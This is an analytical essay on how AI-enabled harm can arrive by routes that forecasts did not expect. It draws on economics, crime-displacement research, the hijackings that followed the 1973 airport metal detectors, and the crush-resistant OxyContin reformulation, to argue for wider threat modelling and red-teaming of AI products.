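# When AI harm arrives by a route the forecasts did not expect: substitution, threat modelling and red-teaming

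## What it means for harm to arrive by substitution

Forecasts of the misuse of artificial intelligence usually pair a harm with the tool people are expected to use, such as propaganda with a text generator or fraud with a cloned voice. Harm arrives by substitution when people cause the predicted harm with something else. After OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it capped the length of the model's output because it feared that propagandists would generate long misleading articles. The cap had little effect on violations of the company's rules, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), and its staff came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading material could be the greater risk.

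Forecasters can name the right harm and the wrong route largely because of ordinary economics. People who want to cause a harm usually have several ways to do it, and they choose by comparing what each way requires with what it brings in. Someone who studies a single tool can be right about everything it can do and still be wrong about whether anyone will bother to use it. A forecast route is the tool and method by which a forecaster expects a harm to come about. Whether people take that route depends as much on the alternatives as on the route itself. Economists have a way of measuring this dependence, and criminologists have spent decades studying what offenders do when one option closes.

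### Substitutes, complements and price

Substitutes, such as coffee and tea, serve the same purpose, so people use more of one when the other becomes more expensive. Complements are used together, like coffee and sugar, so when coffee becomes more expensive, people buy less sugar too. The complements of a harmful tool are whatever it needs to be useful, such as an audience, a payment channel or a supply of photographs.

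The standard measure is cross-price elasticity. OpenStax's *Elasticity in Areas Other Than Price*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, defines it as the percentage change in the quantity of one good that people demand, divided by the percentage change in the price of another. For two routes to a harm, A and B, that gives:

$$E_{BA} = \frac{\%\text{ change in use of B}}{\%\text{ change in price of A}}$$

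A positive number means that the two are substitutes, and a negative number means that they are complements.

Suppose that some people write fake product reviews with a chatbot, while others pay freelancers to write them by hand. Many of the chatbot users also pay for a service that rewords machine-written text so that filters miss it. The cost of using the chatbot then rises by 10 per cent. Use of freelancers rises by 4 per cent, so the elasticity is 4/10, or 0.4, and freelancers are a substitute for the chatbot. Use of the rewording service falls by 3 per cent, so its elasticity is −0.3 and it is a complement.

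Elasticity compares percentage changes, so it does not show how much harm has moved. Suppose the same price rise cuts the chatbot's output from 1,000 fake reviews a month to 920. If freelancers were writing 500 a month, their 4 per cent increase replaces 20 of the 80 lost reviews, and the total falls by 60. If they were writing 1,500 a month, the increase replaces 60 and the total falls by only 20, though the elasticity is 0.4 in both cases. A safeguard on an AI tool therefore achieves less, other things equal, when people already do the same thing without AI on a large scale.

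Even companies with exact prices and full customer records misjudge substitutes. When Netflix raised its price by 60 per cent in 2011, its managers warned that about 600,000 American subscribers might leave, and 810,000 did. OpenStax attributes much of the gap to the close substitutes that had emerged, including Amazon, Hulu and nearby DVD kiosks. People who forecast misuse have no price list or subscriber count, so they should probably expect to do worse.

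"Price" here has to include more than money. The criminologist Hamilton-Smith's *Anticipated Consequences* lists what a burglar needs before a burglary becomes a real option: knowledge of the method, time to plan, tools, perhaps transport, sometimes associates with particular skills, and someone to buy the goods. The approval of friends may matter too. The list builds on *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987), which calls the opportunities, costs and benefits of each kind of crime its "choice-structuring properties". Economists who study illegal drugs use a similar measure, the effective price, which for heroin includes the dollars paid, the drug's purity, the time a buyer spends finding a dealer, and the threat of robbery or arrest. Reputation also counts. A campaign consultant may have the money and skill to fake a video but hold back for fear that exposure would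 damage the business.

A company can make an AI route to harm less attractive without changing its fees, for instance by refusing certain requests or asking users to identify themselves. It can also unintentionally make the route more attractive by making the same capability easier to reach.

What counts as a substitute depends on what the person wants. Hamilton-Smith gives the example of car theft, where joyriders prefer different models from thieves who break cars up for parts. If a manufacturer makes a joyriders' favourite harder to steal, the models to watch are the others that joyriders like. By the same logic, someone who makes fake images for money and someone who makes them to humiliate a classmate may use the same tool today but turn to quite different substitutes if it closes.

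### Displacement and initial choice

Two processes that people often confuse can leave a forecast route unused while the harm continues by another. The better known is displacement, in which a harmful activity moves after someone blocks it. Criminologists distinguish several forms. Offenders may change the time, place, method or kind of target of an offence, or turn to a different offence, and new offenders may replace those the police have removed. The change of method, called tactical displacement, matters most for AI misuse.

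Crime prevented in one place does not always reappear in another, though critics of crime prevention used to assume it did. Hamilton-Smith cites a 1994 review of more than 55 studies, by the criminologist Hesseling, which found no sign of such displacement in 40 per cent of cases. Where offenders did shift, they changed place (53 per cent) or target (48 per cent) more often than method (38 per cent) or type of offence (35 per cent). Hamilton-Smith thinks offenders choose the easiest alternative, staying close to what they already know how to do. The ranking may partly reflect where researchers looked, since evaluators typically compared a project's area with neighbouring ones. It is still a reason to look first at the substitutes that require the least new learning.

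Whether displacement happens depends on how good the alternatives are. Clarke and Weisburd argue in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that offenders switch to another crime to the extent that it offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. In one of their examples, motorcycle thefts fell after Germany made helmets compulsory, with no substantial shift to stealing cars or bicycles. They suggest that neither offered the same thrill, that cars were generally more secure, and that bicycles were a poorer way to get around.

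A preventive measure can even reduce harmful activity among places, people, times or offences that it did not cover, an effect Clarke and Weisburd named diffusion of benefits. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet. The children responsible had learned that cameras could catch them but did not know which buses had one. Well-publicised bans might deter users of an AI product in the same way, if they cannot tell how closely the company is watching.

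In initial choice, people who want to cause harm never take the forecast route, even if nothing blocks it. They compare their options and pick one that takes less money or effort, or they simply use the one they know. *A transformation of political violence* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) describes economic models in which rebels choose between guerrilla warfare and terrorism by weighing the costs and expected returns of each. A group in such a model can settle on guerrilla warfare without ever having tried terrorism.

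Displacement and initial choice look alike afterwards, because both leave little use of the forecast route and heavy use of another, but they differ in timing. Displacement requires a period when people used the forecast route, followed by a block on an identifiable date and then a rise in use elsewhere. Initial choice has no such earlier period of use. A safeguard therefore deserves credit for working on its own target if displacement occurred, but may have prevented nothing if people chose another route from the start. Even after displacement, we still need to find out how much of the harm returned by another route. A company that installs a filter and then sees no misuse cannot tell from that alone which process occurred.

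An awkward case falls in between, where people stay away from the start because they expect a refusal or a ban. The safeguard is working, but there is no earlier use to prove it. One way to check is to look at an unguarded equivalent, such as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If people who want to cause the harm use that model heavily, the safeguards on the commercial product were probably keeping them out. If they ignore it too, they probably didn't find the capability worth using. The comparison is rough, because running an open-weight model takes skill and hardware, and it may be less capable than the commercial one.

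### Where the harm goes instead

The simplest substitute is an older method that doesn't use AI. Someone who wants voters to think a politician was drunk could make a deepfake, which is a realistic image, recording or video of a person made or altered with AI. They could also slow down real footage. The slowed clip is a cheap fake, which is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or relabelling genuine material. It takes little skill to make, and most of what it shows really happened.

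Harm can also come through a neighbouring AI product, or through the same capability in another form factor. A form factor is the shape in which a capability reaches its users, such as a chat window, a button in a social network, a coding agent or a toy. The same model can take more effort to misuse in one form than in another. To misuse an image generator on a separate website, a person has to find it, sign up, upload a picture and describe the result. A button beneath a photograph in a social network removes nearly all of that work, and the network already has the tool's complements, the photographs and the audience. A test of the model alone would miss this difference. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, therefore recommends that testers emulate real attacks on whole systems and go beyond benchmarks of the model.

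Harm can arrive by substitution when AI takes over one step of an operation that people were already running. For example, an influence operation (an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it) may keep its staff, fake accounts and websites, and use a chatbot only for translation. Forecasters who expected AI to replace the old operation will see it still there and may conclude that nothing has changed.

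In economic terms, the chatbot and the old operation are complements. Gleditsch and colleagues offer a definition that suits such cases, where nobody can observe a price. Two activities are substitutes if doing more of one lowers the return from the other, and complements if it raises that return. They used this definition to test the claim that terrorism has been replacing conventional civil war. They found little evidence of strict substitution and more evidence of growing complementarity, with rebels increasingly using terrorist attacks inside civil wars. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, for instance, fought a conventional war in the north while bombing the capital, which forced the government to divert effort from the front. A new method therefore need not compete with an old one, and if the two are complements, cheaper AI means more of the old activity too.

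Threat modelling and red-teaming are two ways to look for harmful routes before anyone uses them. A threat model is a structured account of who might cause which harm, by what means and at what cost. NIST's *threat modeling*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the practice more narrowly as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something such as a piece of data, an application or a system. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it produce or assist harm before others do. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

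Both of the agency's definitions start from a system, so they miss substitutes. A person who slows down a video clip neither attacks an AI system nor exploits a flaw in one. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper that compares AI red-teaming with its older counterpart in computer security, lists "ignoring easier paths to the same end" among the common failures of AI red teams. Easier paths also affect what a successful test means, because they reduce a tool's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

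### How to recognise a miss

Almost any forecast can look foolish in hindsight, so the comparison has to rest on documents. It needs a dated forecast that specifies both a harm and a route, and later records that sort incidents by method, such as company reports on banned accounts, police figures or court cases.

The records also have weaknesses. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Pease as saying that if thwarted burglars scatter into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, even total displacement would disappear into the normal variation in crime rates. Company records have a different problem, since staff mostly find what they built their detectors to find. OpenAI first built its rules and detection around the risks it anticipated, including misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. A log from such a system will tend to make the original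 forecast look more accurate than it was.

The comparison can reveal two kinds of miss. Sometimes the forecasters never listed the route, and sometimes they listed it but gave it little weight and put their effort elsewhere. OpenAI reported both in 2022. Its staff had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, in ways that they had either not anticipated or not expected to be so prevalent. The examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, but the company did not say which kind of miss each one was. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Forecasters who never listed a route needed a wider search, perhaps with people who knew the existing trade in that harm, while those who gave it too little weight needed better estimates of what it cost and how many people would want it.

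A forecast route may also come late. The tool may have been too expensive or unreliable in the year the forecasters had in mind, so people used something else until the price fell. Counting such a forecast as wrong could lead a company to drop a safeguard shortly before it needs one. But lateness is also an easy excuse for a failed forecast, and nobody can rule it out if the forecasters gave no date. It is more believable when recorded use of the route is rising, or when its cost is falling towards that of whatever people use now.

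## Airport metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijacking

From 5 January 1973 the US government required airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons, and airports installed metal detectors for the searches. Hijackers had seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners in the previous five years, compared with 11 attempts in almost four years after the searches began. Within months Time's *American Notes Eureka Something Works* praised the policy as a success, and later research on hijacking has mostly agreed. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero's *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* examined 1,101 attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003 and found that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at checkpoints. It is harder to establish what would-be hijackers did instead.

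### Counting hijackings alone

Five years after the searches began, the economist Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, tried to work out how many hijackings they had prevented. He assumed that hijackers weigh what they hope to gain against the risk of capture, prison and a long sentence. He estimated how strongly they had responded to those risks through 1972, then projected the pattern forward as if there had been no screening and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level of 81 per cent. On those assumptions, there would have been at least 41 more hijackings by the autumn of 1976, and perhaps 60 or more.

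Landes considered two other explanations for the fall in hijackings. The first was that hijacking had been a worldwide fad that was dying out anyway. He used hijackings outside the United States to measure the fad and found that the risk of capture mattered more. He estimated that halving the fad in the peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15 to 19 per cent, while raising the average capture rate from 45 to 80 per cent would have cut them by 55 to 63 per cent. The second was a treaty of February 1973 in which Cuba and the United States agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. But by 1972 only a quarter of hijackers were trying to reach Cuba, so the treaty probably explains only a small part of the fall.

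Landes also estimated that screening added about $194 million to security costs over the period, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented. That is a lot of money even if every prevented hijacking was a clear gain, and Landes could not tell whether it was, because he counted only hijackings. If someone kidnapped an executive in 1974 because he could no longer get a gun onto a plane, Landes would have counted the prevented hijacking but not the kidnapping.

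### Counting other attacks as well

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied other attacks as well as hijackings, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorism (politically motivated attacks that involve more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. As they explain in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001), they expect a terrorist group to divide its resources so that the last dollar spent on each kind of attack brings the same gain. Metal detectors make hijacking more expensive, so they would expect the group to spend more on other kinds of attack.

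Earlier studies had taken one kind of attack at a time and tested whether its level shifted when a policy began. Enders and Sandler used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each series from the recent past of all the series together. To this they added interventions, which are variables that switch from 0 to 1 when a policy starts. A simplified version has two kinds of attack and looks back only one quarter:

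$$H_t = a_1 + b_{11}H_{t-1} + b_{12}K_{t-1} + c_1M_t + e_{1t}$$

$$K_t = a_2 + b_{21}H_{t-1} + b_{22}K_{t-1} + c_2M_t + e_{2t}$$

Here *H* is the number of hijackings in a quarter, *K* is the number of kidnappings, *M* is 0 before 1973 and 1 afterwards, and *e* is what the model leaves unexplained. The detectors' immediate effects are *c*₁ on hijackings and *c*₂ on kidnappings. If *c*₁ is negative and *c*₂ is positive, the two kinds of attack look like substitutes. The *b* terms carry each change into later quarters, so the long-run effect can differ from the immediate one. Suppose *c*₁ is −4, *b*₁₁ is 0.5 and the other *b* terms are zero. Compared with their level without detectors, hijackings are then lower by 4 in the first quarter, by 6 in the second, and eventually by 8.

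Model estimates in Sandler (2003), *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, show that after the detectors came in there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. Threats and incidents involving diplomats also fell. Kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, are expected substitutes because they give a group much of what a hijacking does, including captives to bargain with. According to Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders even described the switch into such attacks as one-for-one.

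Replacing hijackings one for one with other attacks could still have left people worse off. In the five peak years, 305 hijackings worldwide killed 46 people, or about one death for every seven hijackings, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. At that rate, 14 fewer hijackings a quarter would save about two lives, and 7 more assassination attempts would kill more people than that if even half succeeded. But this calculation leaves out rare catastrophes, which matter a great deal here. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed just under 3,000 people.

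The same thing seems to have happened at American embassies. An earlier study that Sandler cites found that attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three after the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976. Attacks on the embassies had usually injured nobody. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, fortification reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations, as attackers waited for diplomats and military staff to leave the secure compounds.

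Of the six policies evaluated, the Reagan administration's "get tough" approach was the least effective. It produced two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, but had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. Attacks on American and British targets surged after the raid, then subsided within months. Sandler suggests that terrorists had brought forward attacks planned for later, so the lull that followed was not evidence that the raid had worked.

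Some attackers kept hijacking planes but switched to weapons that metal detectors miss, replacing metal guns with plastic ones and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. This may be the closest parallel to AI tools in this case, since the harm and the target stayed the same and only the tool changed.

### How firm the estimates are

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations with even moderately rigorous designs. They pooled the findings on airport security and estimated that it reduced hijackings by 6.3 per time period (three months in most of the studies), while other attacks rose by 6.8 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 9.8). When they pooled hijackings and other attacks, the average effect was −0.96 (interval −2.9 to 1.0), which they could not distinguish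 from zero.

The last figure is an average across findings, not the change in the total number of attacks, so it does not prove that the detectors achieved nothing overall. Calculating the total would mean adding up the changes for each type of attack, and these findings overlap too much for that. The same killing can be counted once as an assassination and again as an incident with deaths. Lum and colleagues call their pooling illustrative for reasons like this. The result is compatible with full replacement or with a modest net gain or loss.

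The evidence for substitution comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluated practices, the airport findings come from five studies, four of which used data from the same two decades. Enders and Sandler wrote three of the five, one of them with Cauley, who also co-wrote a fourth. The fifth, by Landes, covered only hijackings. CrimeSolutions rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, which is fair as long as the rating isn't taken to apply to terrorism as a whole.

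The 1993 model may also overstate the effects. By Landes's counts, hijackings worldwide fell from about 15 a quarter in 1968–72 to between four and five afterwards, a drop of about ten. Enders and colleagues had estimated a drop of almost 11 with an earlier model. A model's estimate need not match the raw drop, but the 1993 estimate of 14 looks high, and the figures for substitution come from the same model. Terrorism was also growing for other reasons. State Department totals reprinted by Sandler show an average of 290 transnational attacks a year in 1968–72 and 399 in the next five years. With only 20 quarters of data before the detectors, a variable that switches on in 1973 could pick up some of that growth and make it look like displacement.

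The two sides of the comparison also involve partly different people. In 1969, 96 per cent of those who hijacked American planes wanted to go to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. An assassination would not have got them there. Late in 1971 a new type of hijacker began demanding a ransom and a parachute, and one of the 18 who tried this got away. These hijackers might have turned to kidnapping, but they had no obvious reason to attack a diplomat. World totals cannot show whether the people who stopped hijacking were the same people who began other kinds of attack.

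Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, came closer to testing that. They followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, and looked for changes in their methods, targets and weapons. They found both displacement and diffusion of benefits, as attacks shifted to some alternatives while others declined along with hijacking. They argue that displacement is far from inevitable and depends on the features of the attacks, much as Clarke and Weisburd argued for crime in general. This is probably the best reading of the case. There is good evidence of some substitution, but not enough to support a fixed rate at which other attacks replaced hijackings.

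### How often crime moves in general

Terrorists may be unusually determined, so ordinary offenders are a useful comparison. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, the practice of making particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding where they happen. They concluded that displacement was the exception and that, when it occurred, it was on average smaller than the gains. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, and *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the breakdown.

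| What might change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The often-cited balance in the bottom row between diffusion (benefits spreading) and displacement (crime moving) depends on checks of neighbouring places, which made up nearly half the total and where evaluators found diffusion much more often. In the other 300 checks, they found displacement in 84 (28 per cent) and diffusion in 52 (17 per cent). These figures are more relevant to someone who closes one AI tool and worries that misuse will move to another, because that move isn't between neighbouring places.

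A change of method is the closest match to a change of tool. For changes of method, displacement was nearly twice as common as diffusion, though it was still found in only a minority of checks. If all 49 checks were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 13 and 36 per cent. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because some evaluations contributed several checks. The 22 per cent is also a share of checks, so it does not show how much of the blocked activity came back by another method. In principle, a check could count as displacement whether a few offenders switched methods or nearly all of them did.

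Failing to find displacement is weak evidence that none occurred, especially when offenders may have switched methods. An evaluator can fairly easily compare burglaries in the next neighbourhood, but has to guess which new methods to look for. Offenders may also move to crimes that are hard to detect or rarely reported, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud and shoplifting as examples. The Center accepts that published figures for displacement may therefore be too low, but still judges it a much smaller problem than people used to believe.

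### From street crime to software

Most of this evidence concerns burglary, street drug markets and similar crimes, where changing location or method takes effort. Offenders may have to scout a new area or learn a skill from someone else, and in the drug trade rivals may already control the next corner. Switching takes much less effort when the tool is a program. A person who loses access to one image generator can look for another from home, and downloaded copies keep working after the supplier withdraws the original.

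Workarounds also spread. Sandler noticed that terrorists could adopt one another's innovations as soon as the news media had described them. Similarly, if one person discovers how to get round a filter and posts the instructions, others can follow them. Ways to defeat a new lock spread much more slowly, because a burglar who learns one may teach only a few friends.

Diffusion of benefits may be weaker online as well. Children on the English buses did not know which buses had cameras, but a user can usually find out within a minute whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Users remain uncertain for longer about whether they will be banned or prosecuted, so measures that threaten these penalties are more likely to have wider effects than measures that only block an output.

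The finding about motivation carries over best to AI. A casual shoplifter does not travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, and many people who misuse an AI tool because it is easily available will probably stop when it is removed. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for an alternative, and so are people with an addiction, as the later switch from OxyContin to heroin showed. But even a financial motive does not guarantee a switch. When Sweden tightened identity checks on cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply and researchers saw no move into the other crimes they considered. For committed users of tools that anyone can download, 22 per cent is probably too low a guess, but that does not justify assuming 100 per cent.

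### Measuring the whole family of harms

Whether airport metal detectors reduced attacks depends on which attacks are counted. Taken at face value, the 1993 estimates imply that the detectors prevented 14 hijackings a quarter. A rise in other hostage-takings offset roughly 85 per cent of that gain, leaving a net reduction of about 2 attacks a quarter. If assassinations are also counted, there were about 5 more attacks a quarter than before, leaving aside the fall in threats and diplomatic incidents. An evaluator who chooses which attacks to count after seeing the figures can therefore conclude either that the detectors reduced attacks or that they increased them.

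The first step should be to list other ways of getting what people wanted from the blocked method. A hijacker, for example, might have wanted captives, publicity, a ransom or a free flight. The harms also need separate weights, because a kidnapping and a threatening phone call each count as one incident. Some measures affect all of these methods at once. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from proactive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists. Sandler favours policies that reduce a group's resources, since they should reduce every kind of attack.

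The equivalent for an AI company about to block one way of making abusive images is to start recording abusive images made in other ways before the block takes effect, and where possible to follow the users who lose access. Until it has those records, the company should assume that some of the harm will return by another route. It should not count every blocked request as a harm prevented, but it has no good reason to dismiss the safeguard as useless either.

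## Crush-resistant OxyContin and the move to heroin

Researchers can follow substitution more closely among drugs than among terrorist attacks because death records show which substances were in a person's body. The best-known case began in August 2010, when Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve.

OxyContin pills contain oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, and release it slowly to relieve pain for 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill got the full 12-hour dose at once, which was probably the most dangerous way to take it. When crushed, the new pill went gummy instead of turning to powder. Purdue stopped shipping the old version on 5 August and shipped only the new one from 9 August, at the same price. The change resembled adding a safeguard to a widely used AI product, because the pill stayed on sale and only its misuse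 became harder.

People could still swallow too many pills, and websites explained how to defeat the new design, though the methods were slow. But Purdue was the only legal maker, so nobody else could supply the old pill once stocks ran out. People who wanted its effect had to make do with the new pill, find another drug or stop.

### Comparing states with more and less misuse

Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, the heroin death rate, which had changed little since 1999, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing suggests that people switched to heroin, but federal and state governments were also tightening rules on opioids. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states to try to isolate the effect of the crush-resistant pill.

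If the new pill drove people to heroin, they reasoned, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. In a national survey covering 2004 to 2009, the share of people aged 12 or over who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. Their basic model is:

$$D_{st} = a_s + g_t + d_t M_s + e_{st}$$

Here *D* is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* and year *t*, and *M* is the state's misuse rate before 2010. The term *a* accounts for lasting differences between states, *g* accounts for nationwide changes in each year, and *e* is again the unexplained part. The important term is *d*, the number of extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people associated with each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, relative to 2009. If the new pill caused the rise, *d* should stay near zero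 until 2010 and then climb.

Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had nearly identical levels and trends in heroin deaths. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a fall of 0.8 percentage points in misuse. Each point of misuse that disappeared was therefore associated with 2.5/0.8, or about 3.1, more heroin deaths per 100,000. A full percentage point is more than the gap in earlier misuse between Illinois and Rhode Island. For a more typical gap of 0.23 points, the increase is about 0.57 deaths per 100,000, which is more than half the rate before the rise.

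Alpert and colleagues estimated that heroin deaths would have risen by 21 per cent between 2010 and 2013 without the new pill, instead of the actual 101 per cent. They therefore attributed up to 80 per cent of the increase to the pill's introduction.

They found no matching fall in other deaths. Their estimates for deaths from opioids other than heroin ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive, and none was distinguishable from zero. Their estimates for overdose deaths from all drugs were also indistinguishable from zero, and if anything positive. They conclude that substitution completely undid the benefit, though estimates this noisy are also compatible with a modest net gain or loss.

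### Where heroin was easy to find

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018), Evans, Lieber and Power tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and kept the one where the trends before and after differed most clearly. That month was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks had a clear downturn in the third quarter of 2010, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely cause.

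They also sorted states by how much oxycodone they had received before the change and by how common heroin deaths had been, a rough measure of how easily people could buy heroin. Where both were high, heroin deaths accelerated most, and the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew slightly faster than before. Where oxycodone use had been high but heroin was scarce, the combined rate grew more slowly, so the new pill may have saved lives there. But heroin was cheap in much of the country. The inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram had fallen from over $3,000 in 1981 to under $500 in 2012, and some dealers took telephone orders and delivered to suburbs and rural areas.

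Evans and colleagues report one additional heroin death nationally for every opioid death the new pill prevented. However, they detected no break in the combined death rate, which is consistent with one-for-one replacement but does not establish it.

Many people probably switched to another prescription painkiller before heroin. In *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) studied Opana ER, a rival slow-release painkiller that people could still crush. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin changed, making up for about 41 per cent of the fall in OxyContin use, though not all Opana use was misuse. In February 2012 its maker also introduced a crush-resistant version, and states where Opana had become popular then had a further wave of heroin deaths. Graham and colleagues estimate that if the route through Opana had closed when OxyContin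 changed, heroin deaths would have grown by up to a third less between 2009 and 2016. Earlier studies had attributed this later wave to OxyContin alone. The sequence fits well with Hamilton-Smith's view that offenders choose the easiest alternative, since switching to another legal pill was a smaller change than switching to heroin.

### How new demand changed the market

Over the first three years, the new pill seems to have replaced deaths from one drug with deaths from another, with little change in the total. The later figures are worse. Between 2009 and 2017, the overdose death rate rose by 27 per 100,000 in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one per 100,000 in the ten least affected, according to *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

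*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the state comparison to 2017. In states where OxyContin misuse had been more common before the new pill, heroin deaths began to rise faster in 2011. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, began to do the same in 2013, and cocaine deaths also rose after a delay. Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 (14 per cent) in 2013 and by 11.6 per 100,000 in 2017, more than doubling the rate they would otherwise have expected that year.

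They attribute the growth to suppliers' responses. People who could no longer get a crushable pill bought from illegal dealers instead, and the extra demand gave those dealers a reason to expand and look for cheaper ingredients. Fentanyl is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so a small amount is enough. Dealers first used it as a cheap filler in bags sold as heroin. It later turned up in cocaine, which exposed people who may never have misused a painkiller. Cocaine deaths that did not involve synthetic opioids stayed roughly flat, so fentanyl was probably responsible for the rise in cocaine deaths.

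The substitute had become cheaper and more potent, which made it better for sellers, but it was also more likely to kill buyers. Fentanyl then began to replace heroin. The Wilson Center's *The U.S. Fentanyl Boom and the Mexican Opium Crisis* estimates that demand for Mexican heroin fell by 7 billion pesos ($364 million), wiping out the profits of opium poppy farmers.

A safeguard can therefore bring its substitute more customers, whose money can fund improvements to it. Similarly, people who lose access to a mainstream AI tool might start paying for one without safeguards. Their subscriptions would help its developers improve it, and the improved version might attract people who had never misused the original. The risk is greatest when the substitute still needs investment and had few paying customers before. If people switch to a free program that already works well, they bring in little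 money to improve it.

### Whether fewer people started

Defenders of the new pill can reply that the early figures mostly reflect people who were already misusing opioids, and that a pill that is hard to crush might stop others from starting. Alpert and colleagues raised this possibility, and thought such pills might work better in countries where opioid problems were only beginning. Evans and colleagues noted that deaths among heroin addicts occur on average five to ten years after they start using the drug, so the full effect could take a decade or more to emerge. But they roughly estimated only about 120 fewer deaths a year in the long run.

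Powell and Pacula looked for signs that fewer people were starting to misuse opioids. If so, the link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths should have weakened over time. Instead, it grew stronger until 2016 and dipped only in 2017. First-time admissions to treatment for heroin and other opioids also rose faster in the states with more earlier misuse. A first admission can come years after first use, so someone who entered treatment in 2015 may have started in 2008. These data are evidence against a large early benefit, but they provide little evidence about people who were still children in 2010.

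### How far to trust the state comparison

The comparison assumes that without the new pill, heroin deaths in states with high and low OxyContin misuse would have continued on parallel trends. The evidence for this is fairly good up to 2013. Misuse of OxyContin predicts the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general does not. The result also holds without Florida, where the authorities were shutting down clinics that sold opioids freely.

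The assumption is weaker for the fentanyl years. Dealers have historically sold white powder heroin east of the Mississippi and black tar heroin to the west. If fentanyl was easier to mix into powder, it might have spread first in eastern states whatever happened to OxyContin. Misuse varied considerably even between neighbouring states, which reduces but does not remove this worry.

The national totals also depend on extrapolation. Powell and Pacula reached 11.6 deaths per 100,000 by multiplying their 2017 estimate of 20.4 deaths per percentage point by the country's earlier misuse rate, which the two figures imply was about 0.57 per cent. In effect, they compared the United States with a country where nobody had misused OxyContin, though no state had a misuse rate close to zero. The calculation also implies that overdose deaths would have gradually fallen without the new pill, which they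 accept may be a result of extrapolating too far.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Of 153 OxyContin users in a survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had chosen heroin, which is about 23 per cent of the whole group. The state estimates imply three or four extra heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. If only 230 of those 1,000 switched to heroin, between 1 and 2 per cent of the switchers died each year, compared with the 0.5 per cent that Evans and colleagues use for heroin users in general. New users may be at greater risk, and people may have hidden their OxyContin misuse in the national survey, in which case more people switched than the survey suggests. The state estimate could also be too high.

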